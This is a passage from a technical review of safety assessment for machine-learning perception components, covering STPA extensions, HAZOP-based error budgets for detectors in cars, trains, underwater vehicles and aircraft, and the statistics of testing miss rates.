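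HILLS is weakest where it links the levels. The analyst looks for matching guidewords, so "no localisation" at the life-cycle level suggests a possible link to "no action" at the system level. Matching words may be a reasonable prompt, but they are not evidence of cause and effect. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that two experts may choose different words for the same problem. They also sketch a Bayesian network that would assign probabilities to the links, but they use illustrative values and describe its practical use as an open challenge.

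### DeepSTPA

A year later, an overlapping team extended STPA in a similar way. Qi and colleagues had surveyed 31 papers on STPA and learning systems, selected from 144 candidates. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none examined the network's internal workings. The team designed DeepSTPA to fill both gaps.

They demonstrate it on an emergency braking system whose controller is trained by reinforcement learning. A deep Q-network estimates the total reward that will follow each available braking action, and in normal use the controller picks the action with the highest estimate.

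The analysis begins, as in ordinary STPA, with the losses: damage to the car, damage to its surroundings, and injury. Most of what is new comes in the second step, where the analyst draws the developers as controllers alongside the usual loop of sensors, controller and brakes. The developers design the reward and the simulated scenarios, set up the training, evaluate the result and install it in the car, and data from one stage feeds the next. For a detector trained on labelled images, data preparation replaces the reward and scenarios. The analyst then draws the network's layers as separate elements, each receiving a signal and passing one on.

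The third step is to look for unsafe control actions in the enlarged diagram. DeepSTPA divides the "given" type into "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed". The braking case has five entries:

- **UCA-1:** incomplete reward function design.
- **UCA-2:** wrong hyperparameter setting. A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose before training.
- **UCA-3:** the braking component does not provide the correct action signal.
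- **UCA-4:** the kernel size or stride in a convolutional layer is too large, so the layer extracts too little information.
- **UCA-5:** the network's estimate of the best action's value differs from the true value.

An analyst using ordinary STPA would find UCA-3 from the operational loop. The first two entries come from the development loops and the last two from inside the network. In the fourth step, the analyst writes causal scenarios. For UCA-5, these include poor generalisation to new situations and rewards that arrive too rarely for the network to learn from. In the fifth step, the analyst derives requirements, such as adding varied training data and giving intermediate rewards.

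The entry on the reward function deserves the most attention. Qi and colleagues explain that a developer may forget secondary goals. If the developers of the braking car penalise collisions with pedestrians but ignore traffic behind, training could produce a controller that brakes hard even when a collision is unlikely. UCA-1 is printed only as a phrase, but an analyst can complete it: "The developers provide a reward function with no penalty for needless braking when a lorry is close behind." A tester can then simulate a lorry close behind the car and count the needless stops.

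The kernel entry, UCA-4, is harder to use. A convolutional layer slides a small window across its input and computes a value at each position. Kernel size is the width of the window, and stride is how far it moves each time. A long stride skips positions and can lose detail. Qi and colleagues state that a larger kernel also extracts less information, but this is not generally true, because a wider window takes in more of the surroundings. UCA-4 also describes a possible cause of an unsafe command rather than the command itself, and Leveson and Thomas warn against mixing causes with commands at this step.

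Even if the entry is right in principle, naming a layer does not show that the layer caused an error. Developers could test this by training several copies of the network with each of two kernel sizes, keeping everything else the same, and comparing their errors in the same scenarios. They would need several copies because results vary with the random starting point of training. Qi and colleagues report no such experiment.

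Their evidence that DeepSTPA is better than STPA is a table of their own ratings. They judge that STPA identifies hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", and rate DeepSTPA high in cost and difficulty and STPA low. The baseline was an analysis of a braking system by Sun, Li and Zio, who had compared four hazard analysis methods. The comparison with DeepSTPA is based mainly on the size of the control diagrams, on the reasoning that more control actions can lead to more hazards. A method that adds loops to the diagram is bound to do well on that measure. The extra entries could still be valuable, but the table does not show how many correspond to real errors.

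Two later variants of STPA, RL-STPA and UniSTPA, belong with the assessment of learned planners.

### Known limitations of neural networks

An analyst can also begin with the weaknesses that neural networks are known to have and work towards the hazards. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, do this for camera perception in cars that can drive themselves without constant supervision. They consider five limitations:

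- **Generalisation:** the network does badly on conditions unlike its training data.
- **Efficiency:** it needs so much computing that its output may come late.
- **Explainability:** developers cannot trace why it gave an output.
- **Plausibility:** it can be confident in a physically absurd output, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air.
- **Robustness:** small changes to the input, including deliberate ones, can upset the output.

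These sources of error do not correspond one-to-one with the six failure modes. Poor efficiency leads to late output, while poor generalisation could lead to almost any of the six. Poor explainability produces no particular wrong output, but it can make the other problems harder to find.

Pavlitska and colleagues assess each limitation for both accidents and attacks. They rate accidents by severity, exposure and controllability, following ISO 26262, and attacks by potential harm and feasibility, following ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. In one attack, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network interpret the vehicle as empty road. They rate this risk as high, although the attacker needs to get physically close. In another, the attacker slows perception down with rapid scene changes such as flickering lights, which they rate as a medium risk. Assessing attacks is a useful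 addition because most of the perception guidewords would not lead a team to think of attackers.

They single out poor generalisation and poor robustness as high-risk areas, but acknowledge that the ratings are based on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. An assessor can use the five limitations as prompts, but should not treat the ranking as a measurement.

### Choosing a method

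Independent comparisons of hazard analysis methods are scarce. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) reports a preliminary rating in which experts considered whether each method could handle technical faults, human operators and performance insufficiencies. The paper recommends either a broad method with suitable extensions, such as STPA, or a technical method combined with one for human factors. The ratings concern what each method can be applied to. A trial in which separate teams analysed the same learned component by different methods would be much stronger evidence, but none of the papers in this section reports one.

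On present evidence, a team with limited time should start by applying guidewords to the component's outputs, because every row can lead directly to a test. The team should then examine data collection, labelling and, for planners, the reward function, where people make mistakes that others can check. It can leave the layers of the network until developers have a specific error to explain. HILLS allows for this, since an analyst may stop before the inner level if remedies at the other levels deal with all the hazards.

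Analysts must also judge how many guidewords to use. Guiochet's *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that results become doubtful with too many or too few, and that success depends greatly on the analysts. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) derives eight hazards for a driverless depot vehicle from four guidewords, one of which is "intermittent". These may be enough for the functions of a slow vehicle in a depot, but they would leave a gap for a street camera because none covers misclassification.

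### Deciding that the list is good enough

Guidance differs on what developers must show. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts a hazard analysis as complete and valid if suitably qualified people have followed appropriate methods. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) go further and require developers to demonstrate that the hazardous scenarios they have identified are complete and correct, and to argue separately for confidence in them.

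Nobody can prove that a list of failure modes is complete for a city street, but an assessor can check whether the team applied every guideword to every output and recorded a reason for each combination it dismissed. Every remaining row should have a test rule and a link to a fault tree event or an unsafe control action. A row such as "low prediction accuracy" is inadequate because it has neither.

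Asking a second team to draw up its own list gives a rough idea of what is missing. Suppose one team finds 20 failure modes, the other finds 18, and 15 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every mode was equally easy to find, the estimated total is

$$\frac{20\times 18}{15}=24.$$

The two lists together contain 23 different modes, so about one remains unfound. This estimate is probably too low, because two teams using the same guidewords will tend to overlook the same modes, and some modes are harder to think of than others.

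An analyst can get another list from a language model with little effort. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, and compares the losses that models from different vendors listed for an emergency braking system. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed nine, including driver distress from false braking. An item that appears on only one list is worth investigating. Agreement between models is less informative, because they were trained on much of the same text.

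### How gaps show up in testing

The best way to check the list is to take real errors from test drives, including any that people noticed but the scoring software missed, and assign each one to a row. Some will not fit any row. For example, the six-row table has no obvious place for an error in which the detector merges two pedestrians into one box, so the team must decide whether to add a row or broaden an existing one.

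If the car hits a pedestrian in simulation while every listed failure mode stays within its limit, then a mode is missing, a limit is too loose, or the fault is elsewhere in the car. The Uber case shows the danger of a short list. A tester who counted only missed objects could have scored Herzberg as detected, even though the system kept discarding the record of where she was going as it changed her label.

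A row with no errors also needs an explanation. The detector may be good in that respect, or the tests may have given it no chance to fail. For example, flicker cannot appear in still photographs, and late reports cannot be measured if every pedestrian was already close when the recording began.

The list can also go out of date. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems, warns that an analysis loses much of its value when the implementation differs significantly from the design or from the analysts' understanding of it. Retraining can create such a difference even if the design stays the same. If developers add "person on scooter" as a new class, some people whom the old detector correctly labelled as pedestrians may get the new label, and a controller that brakes only for pedestrians will not brake for them.

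## Deriving the error rate a learned component must meet

With a list of failure modes, testers know what to count, but not how many failures are too many. *The missing link* illustrates this gap with two sample claims from an earlier safety case template. One is that an autonomous vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles. The other is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not connect the two, so a reader cannot tell whether 87% is good enough to meet the crash limit.

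Engineers decide how often the whole system may cause harm, then derive a limit for the learned component from that figure. This limit, called the component's safety budget, is the highest probability of a harmful failure that the safety assessment allows.

### How safe the whole system must be

Dong and colleagues found no commonly accepted way to set a safety target for systems that contain machine learning, so they used principles that regulators apply elsewhere.

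UK law introduced the principle, now common in industries such as nuclear power, that the risk left after all safety measures should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Engineers weigh the remaining risk against the cost and effort of reducing it further. Under ALARP, the makers of the braking car should fit a camera that halves the remaining risk if it is cheap, but may decline if it is prohibitively expensive. ALARP helps designers judge a proposed improvement but does not provide a number to start from.

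French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones, and the US regulator of medical devices applies a similar test. If the previous model of the braking car had only the radar, which misses one pedestrian in a hundred, the new car would be allowed to fail on about one demand in a hundred. Engineers can set this target immediately if someone has measured the old system's failure rate. But a less reliable old system sets a looser target, and a driverless car may have no close predecessor.

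For many learning systems, Dong and colleagues favour a comparison with human performance. Studies of self-driving cars have used targets ranging from as safe as a human driver to a hundred times safer. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) take one severe accident per 100,000 hours of driving as the human benchmark and examine what a car's perception must achieve to meet it. From drone recordings of German motorways, they estimate that about 18 seconds pass between hazards, defined as moments when a collision with another vehicle could be less than five seconds away.

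Popov and colleagues had no data on how often an overlooked hazard leads to an accident, and in their mildest case they assumed about one in 9,000. On that assumption, a car that overlooks five hazards in 10,000 has about an 8% chance of an accident in 9,100 hours, or just over a year of non-stop driving. A driver who matched the human benchmark would have about a 9% chance over the same period. The car can overlook hazards far more often than it may crash because most overlooked hazards don't cause an accident. But the best detectors they cite missed 1% of objects, which is twenty times the car's rate in this example. If overlooked hazards led to accidents twice as often as assumed, the car could overlook only half as many.

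The target "as safe as a human driver" is also ambiguous unless it specifies the type of harm. Popov and colleagues report that human drivers go several million kilometres between injuries and hundreds of millions between deaths. If their car overlooked only one hazard in 10,000, it would have a severe accident about every 50 million kilometres, which is better than the human record for injuries but worse than the record for deaths.

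Engineers can also set the target by severity, as aviation does. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, allow a driverless freight train to miss an obstacle once in 10 million hours because, they argue, a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. To convert this target into an error rate for the detector, engineers need to know how often obstacles appear. A train that meets one every 1,000 hours may miss one in 10,000 obstacles, while a train that meets one every ten hours may miss only one in a million.

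### From HAZOP to a component budget

Dong and colleagues also give a procedure for deriving a learned component's target from the system's target. They demonstrate it on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects assets such as pipelines and wind farm cables, then docks by itself. The vehicle has a stereo camera and uses YOLO to recognise objects.

The analysts begin with what the mission must achieve. The vehicle should recognise every asset it has come to inspect, hit nothing, keep a minimum distance from each asset and dock safely. They then apply HAZOP guidewords to the data that passes between the vehicle's modules. One row reads, in substance:

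| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data flow | From object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning |
| Guideword | Wrong value |
| Cause | Misclassification |
| Consequences | Erratic navigation, unsafe distance to assets, collision, failed inspection |
| Mitigations | Acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, a wider distance when the vehicle is uncertain |

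The mitigations can add new properties that the mission must satisfy, in which case the team repeats the HAZOP.

A HAZOP row does not convert directly into a fault tree, because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore write out event chains, each linking one cause to one consequence through intermediate events. The chain for this row starts with a misclassified asset, passes through three intermediate events and ends with the loss of the safe distance. In this vehicle, the detector would pass the wrong label to the path planner, the planner could plot a route too close to the asset, and the controller would steer along it.

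Dong and colleagues require the vehicle to keep its distance "once an asset is detected and recognised". Read literally, this excludes the misclassification considered here, because the vehicle has not recognised the asset. The top event should refer to the vehicle's true distance from any asset, recognised or not.

Each chain then becomes one path through a fault tree. The misclassification is a basic event, the lost distance is the top event, and the analysts add gates where several chains meet. They can calculate upwards from known failure probabilities, or downwards from the target to set budgets. Many allocations satisfy the same target, so the analysts try several to find one that the developers can achieve. If the detector cannot meet its share, the developers retrain it or improve another part, and the analysts calculate again.

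Dong and colleagues propose human divers and the operators of remotely controlled vehicles as the benchmark, but they don't give a numerical target. They warn that data on how well these people perform may be lacking, and they urge the industry to collect it.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the vehicle's owner accepts losing safe distance on one mission in 1,000 and allots half of this to misclassification. If each mission passes 20 assets, misclassification may cause a loss of safe distance on 5 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches. If the acoustic guidance keeps the vehicle at a safe distance in nine out of ten misclassified approaches, the detector may misclassify ten times as many, or one asset in 4,000. An assessor could use this figure to set the minimum classifier reliability, which the HILLS analysis of a similar vehicle left as X. The factor of ten holds only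 if the acoustic system works that well when the detector fails, which requires separate evidence.

Sometimes no amount of retraining will bring a component within its error budget. Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from published performance data that a single learned channel could not reach their target for freight trains, so they paired a neural network with conventional image processing. The train treats the track as blocked if either reports an obstacle. They calculate that three such pairs together would miss fewer than one obstacle per 10 million hours. This result, too, depends on the channels failing independently.

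### Pai's aircraft braking example

Pai takes the derivation as far as an error rate per image. His example is an aircraft emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect no-entry signs during taxiing and warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. The pilots are still responsible for seeing the signs, so a failure of the system is classed as minor, with a limit of one failure per 1,000 flight hours.

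Pai takes the system and its budgets from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), which allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the learned component missing a sign. An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴. He labels the result a limit per taxi operation, but it works as a limit per sign because he has already divided by the number of signs. The system may therefore miss at most one sign in 5,000.

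Pai keeps the budgets but corrects the fault tree. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, but an alert can also be missing because the detector fails to recognise the sign, even when all the equipment is running. Pai therefore classes missing alerts as malfunctions, along with false alerts. He also enters the detector's insufficient performance as a basic event, which departs from normal aviation practice.

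The system must allow for an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. A pilot who takes three seconds to react covers 46 metres before braking, and the aircraft needs another 20 metres to stop. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The detector processes 12 images in this time. Ordinary software then counts the detections and confirms the sign if there are at least six, consecutive or not, so the system fails to confirm a sign if the detector misses it in seven or more images.

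Let p be the probability that the detector misses the sign in one image. If the 12 results are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of missing the sign is

$$P_{\text{sign missed}}=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

Each term gives the probability of exactly i misses. The symbol in large brackets is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images the detector misses. There are 792 ways to miss seven images, so with p = 0.1 the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. The total reaches the full budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore limits the detector's true miss rate to 0.124 and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing to leave a margin.

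Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues had derived looser requirements, a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image with five detections needed for confirmation. They used a Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial well only when misses are rare, and acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. Their values give 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ in the binomial formula, twice Pai's budget.

### Twelve images of the same sign

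By this calculation, a system whose detector misses one image in ten misses only one sign in 20,000. All of this improvement comes from treating the images as independent. Yet the camera takes them within 1.2 seconds, from points about a metre and a half apart, so they look nearly alike. If the 12 images always succeed or fail together, the miss rate per sign is also 0.1, which is 500 times the budget. Changing the number of detections needed would not help, because the detector would find the sign in either all 12 images or none.

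Real detectors fall between these extremes, and there is good evidence that their misses persist. Popov and colleagues ran a lidar-based detector on recordings of road traffic and estimated that a missed object stayed missed for an average of between a handful and about 50 frames. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a detector that lost a tracked car for three time steps, probably because the car was distant and its dark surface absorbed the laser light, and then found it again. Tracking software that assumed independent misses at a rate of 0.05 would lower its estimate of the probability that the car existed from 99.9% to 11% after the third miss. Motro and Ghosh instead gave each object a hidden state, detectable or not, that tends to carry over from one step to the next. In one version of this model, the estimate would still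 be 87.5%. The change improved tracking with all three detectors they tried, which would be surprising if misses were independent.

Whether misses can be treated as independent between frames also depends on their cause. According to *The missing link*, independence can be a reasonable assumption when precipitation causes the misses, because raindrops move between one image and the next. It is not reasonable when the cause is a car's reflective surface, which stays reflective across images.

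Even mild persistence is enough to break Pai's budget. Suppose the detector misses 55% of images that follow a miss and 5% of those that follow a detection. It still misses one image in ten on average, and the effect of a miss halves with each new image, so little of it remains after half a second. The system would nevertheless miss about 1.5% of signs. The table compares several detectors that all miss one image in ten:

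| How the misses fall | Share of signs missed | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| One or two on every sign | 0 | Within it |
| Independently | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter of it |
| In short runs, as above | 0.015 | 76 times |
| On all 12 images of a sign or on none | 0.1 | 500 times |
| On exactly seven images of some signs and none of the rest | 0.17 | 857 times |

The last row is the worst case. Each missed sign requires at least seven missed images, and a miss rate of p produces an average of 12p missed images per sign, so the share of signs missed cannot exceed 12p/7. To guarantee the budget without knowing how the misses are distributed, engineers would need 12p/7 to be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. This gives a miss rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per image, more than 800 times stricter than Pai's requirement.

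### Specifying and verifying

Pai replies that he assumes independence only to specify the requirements, not to verify them. He also argues that random misses lie between the ideal case, where the detector is always right, and the worst case, where it always fails. He concludes that any component shown in testing to meet the requirements will also meet the budget.

The reply works because Pai's requirements include the per-sign limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A component that passes a test of that limit meets the budget, whatever assumption produced the other numbers. The reply does not work for the per-image requirement alone. A detector could recognise 4,999 signs in every image and miss the next one in all 12 images. Its miss rate per image would be 0.0002, 500 times better than Pai requires, but missing that one sign would use up the entire budget.

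A detector can also fail the per-image requirement and still meet the budget. Suppose it misses each sign in the first five images, while the sign is still small, and detects it in the remaining seven. Its per-image miss rate is 0.42, which exceeds the limit of 0.1, but it confirms every sign.

Pai also requires that the share of misses among the 12 images not exceed 0.187, which allows at most two. This would close the gap if it applied to every sign, because the system could then never reach seven misses. But Pai derives the figure from the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, and a detector with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 would exceed it on 11% of signs. The figure can therefore hardly be a limit for each sign, and as a limit on the average it has the same weakness as the per-image rate.

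The per-image figure is best treated as a design target for developers training the network. A detector that misses the sign in half of all images probably needs more work. The evidence for the safety case has to come from counting missed signs, with each approach to a sign as one trial. Each trial takes far more effort than labelling a photograph, and verifying a limit of one in 5,000 takes many trials.

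Engineers can also write the requirement for the sequence of images from the start. In their report on a camera-based landing system, Daedalean, which develops aircraft vision systems, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, specify the probability of failing to detect a runway in view for more than a given number of seconds. The system temporarily lost its landing guidance during two approaches in a flight test, and the fault tree for that failure includes the event "consecutive CNN false negatives" (a CNN is the type of neural network that processes the images). A run of misses is therefore a single event with its own probability, which engineers don't have to derive from a rate per image. For the braking car, the equivalent event would be "no report before the pedestrian is 15 metres away".

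### False alarms

Pai's calculation covers only occasions when a sign is present. He assumes that the scene contains nothing the detector could mistake for a no-entry sign, and leaves false detections to later work. He acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

In Pai's fault tree, missed signs and false confirmations both fall under the event limited to 2 × 10⁻⁴, but he allocates the whole budget to missed signs. If half of it went to false confirmations, the highest permissible miss rate would fall from 0.124 to 0.111 per image, even with independent images.

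It also hides a trade-off in the choice of six detections. Suppose the detector wrongly reports a sign in one image in ten when none is there, and suppose for simplicity that all errors are independent:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image within the budget | Chance of a false confirmation in 12 images without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.172 | 4.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 6 | 0.124 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
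| 7 | 0.083 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Requiring fewer detections makes the required miss rate easier to meet but false alerts more common. Ten minutes of taxiing contain about 500 periods of 1.2 seconds, so if an alert requires six detections, the crew would get a false alert on roughly one in four ten-minute taxis. Pilots may start to ignore the system if false alerts are that frequent, and a version that brakes automatically would stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

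Popov and colleagues included false alarms in their model of motorway driving and found that they barely changed the accident rate. However, they assumed, without supporting measurements, that at most one false alarm in 100,000 leads to an accident. Daedalean and the FAA set a separate target for false positives, expressed as a number per flight hour during the landing phase, so that engineers cannot meet the limit on missed runways simply by making the detector report more runways.

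## Measuring how often a perception component is wrong

The learned component's share of the aircraft braking system's safety budget is at most one missed no-entry sign in 5,000. The most direct check is to take the finished system past many signs and count the ones it misses.

Suppose it passes n signs and misses none. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

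$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This value is a 95% upper confidence bound. It falls to 2 × 10⁻⁴ if the system encounters about 15,000 signs without missing one, which takes 7,500 flights at two signs per flight. A system whose true miss rate exceeds the budget has less than a 5% chance of passing this test.

Good systems can fail this test too. A system that misses signs at half the permitted rate would get through 15,000 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer but longer:

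| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a system with half the permitted rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% |
| 5 | 52,600 | 57% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they begin with the first row and move down each time the system misses a sign, a bad system gets several chances to pass.

The encounters must also be independent, and repeated approaches to the same sign may not be. If testers approach 300 signs 50 times each, and the system always gives the same result for the same sign, they have 300 independent trials rather than 15,000. The bound is then 1%, which is fifty times the budget. Adding more signs, airports and weather conditions would improve this test far more than repeating laps of the same taxiway.

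At such low rates, mistakes in the reference data also matter. If the people who mark the signs in the recordings overlook one in 1,000, and the detector tends to overlook the same ones, the test can leave more misses uncounted than the whole budget allows. A surveyed map of the airport's signs is a safer reference than labels made from the video.

### Counting images

Pai calculates a test size for the miss rate per image, which is a different quantity. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to fall from its true value, whatever their distribution. For a tolerance ε and a probability δ of exceeding it, the number of images needed is

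$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Pai allows his detector a miss rate of up to 0.1 in testing and a true miss rate of up to 0.124. He sets the tolerance to 0.012, half the difference between these limits, and δ to 0.001, so the test requires 26,393 images. If the detector misses exactly 0.1 of them, its true miss rate is at most 0.112, with 99.9% confidence.

The images must be independent, so the tester can safely take only one from each encounter. At the 95% confidence used for the sign test, Pai's formula requires about 12,800 images and therefore as many encounters. This is nearly as much work as the sign test's 15,000 encounters, and it establishes only the per-image rate, which does not guarantee that the component stays within the budget for missed signs.

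Pai acknowledges that the formula is pessimistic and suggests approximating the binomial distribution with a normal one. For a miss rate near 0.1, this reduces the requirement to about 6,800 images at his confidence level. Hoeffding's inequality is much more pessimistic for rare failures, because its bound does not tighten when nearly all the results are successes and so vary little. With no misses, a one-sided version would need 37 million encounters to show a miss rate no higher than 2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 15,000 for the exact calculation.

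Some components produce outputs that can't simply be counted as hits or misses. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and a regression network outputs a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian. *Single-Valued Risk Estimation for Segmentation and Regression Software with Dependent Data* (2025) proposes a high-confidence upper bound on the probability of failure on demand for both types, without requiring independent data. The bound is a single number, so an analyst can enter it in a fault tree.

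### Conformal prediction

So far the tester has measured the error rate of a fixed detector. In conformal prediction, the developer instead chooses a maximum error rate and uses data to adjust the detector's output to meet it.

For the sign detector, the developer could record the detector's score for each of n real signs and set the reporting threshold at the lowest score. A new sign from the same conditions then has at most a 1 in (n + 1) chance of scoring below the threshold. With 4,999 signs, this limit is the required 1 in 5,000.

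That guarantee is an average over all the sets of signs the developer might have collected. For one particular set, there is a 37% chance that the threshold misses more than one sign in 5,000. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 15,000 signs, as many as the direct test needs.

A low threshold can also give the crew many false alerts. If one of the recorded signs was almost invisible in fog and scored 0.01, the detector must now report anything that scores at least 0.01. In the usual form of conformal prediction, the output is a set of labels that contains the right one with the chosen probability. The set {sign, no sign} always contains the right label, but it doesn't tell the crew whether there is a sign.

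In *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023) relate the size of the prediction sets to top-k accuracy, which is how often the right label is among the model's k highest-ranked labels. If the right label is among a network's top three only 99% of the time, sets of three labels cannot contain it 99.98% of the time.

*Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Scheerer, Take and Klamroth, 2024) uses conformal prediction to derive a lower bound on reliability, the probability that a prediction is correct. Subtracting this bound from one gives an upper bound on the error rate per input, the quantity an analyst needs. Carlevaro and Narteni (2024) use a related method to keep an image classifier's error on one chosen class below a level the user sets. This suits a pedestrian detector, for which a miss is usually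 worse than a false alarm, but the tester still has to measure false alarms separately.

### Bounds from the training data

A developer may hope to avoid a separate test by using the training data. The difficulty is that training selects a model because it does well on those data, so its error on them is usually too low. A generalisation bound adds a correction:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{error on the training data} + \text{a term for the complexity of the model}.$$

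With a stated probability, the bound holds for every model that training could have produced, including the one it did produce. In a simple version, the extra term for |H| possible models and n training examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. With a million training images, the extra term in the bound is about 2.4. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound doesn't narrow the range of possible error rates.

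Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using such bounds in hazard analyses. They acknowledge that traditional bounds do not work for deep networks and that newer bounds were still orders of magnitude away from the measured error. An assessor who needs a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ therefore needs fresh test data. The newer bounds did tend to rank networks in the right order, so a developer could use them to choose between candidates.

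In their procedure, developers train the network, measure its error and compute the bound, then add data and repeat if the bound is too high. They warn that adding hand-picked difficult cases can make the training data differ from the conditions of use. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that some version passes by chance. If 20 versions of a network all miss signs at exactly the maximum permitted rate, and each takes a new test with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers should therefore choose their final version using other data and save the formal test for that version.

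Kaindl and Kramer also suggest that a classifier may have different error rates in different contexts, as hardware does at different temperatures. An assessor can measure the rate in each context and combine the results.

### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

Suppose testers give the pedestrian detector 10,000 demands in each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Share of demands in use | Misses in 10,000 | Share × miss rate |
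|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.70 | 1 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Wet day | 0.20 | 2 | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Dry night | 0.08 | 5 | 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Wet night | 0.02 | 50 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Adding up the last column gives an estimated miss rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing the 58 misses by 40,000 demands would give 1.45 × 10⁻³, nearly six times as much, because wet nights made up a far larger share of the test than they will of the car's driving. If the mix of conditions changes, the analyst can change the weights and recalculate without another test.

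This is Pai's formula for the error rate λ, with similar inputs grouped into cells:

$$\lambda=\sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i,$$

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate within that cell. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) built a reliability model on this sum in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, and Dong and colleagues extended it in an article that reached its journal in 2023. Their cells are tiny. Instead of collecting new recordings for each one, they generate many slight variations of inputs by computer and check whether the classifier still gives the right label.

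Their main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, the railway company. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. A network learns to tell the classes apart, and the task is to find an upper bound on the probability that it misclassifies the next point.

The closest two points of different classes are 0.004013 apart. Dong and colleagues therefore divide the square into cells 0.004 wide, so that no cell should contain both classes. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

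The paper estimates how often inputs fall in each cell using kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over every data point and adds the bumps together. Multiplying the height of this surface at the centre of a cell by the cell's area gives the probability that an input falls in that cell. This step needs no labels, so developers of a real system could use large amounts of unlabelled recordings.

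The third step is to **measure the error rate in each cell** by generating random points there and counting how many the network misclassifies. This requires knowing the right class. If the cell's data points all have the same label, the method uses that label. If the cell contains data points of both classes despite its small size, the method sets the error rate to 1, the worst case. If the cell has no data points, the method uses the class that the network gives to most of the random points.

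The estimated overall error rate is the sum of each cell's probability times its error rate. The variance V combines the uncertainties in all the cell probabilities and error rates. The upper bound, at 97.5% confidence, is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of V.

The model rests on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs of different classes lie some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal this distance | New data may contain a closer pair |
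| The data come from the operational profile | Developers often collect as many rare cases as common ones |
| All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same correct label | The estimated minimum distance is too large |
| The network does better than random guessing in every cell | The network gets a whole cell wrong |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Natural variation, such as changing light, follows a pattern |
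| The estimates for different cells are independent | Neighbouring cells share the same data and the same network |
| For images, nearly all the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of regions | The estimated profile or the local error rates are also uncertain |

Dong and colleagues discuss most of these problems. They suggest reweighting unrepresentative data, re-estimating the minimum distance as data arrive, and asking people to label cells where the network may be unreliable. They make the independence assumption largely to keep the mathematics manageable, and they concede that it is hard to justify.

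### An estimate far below the test error

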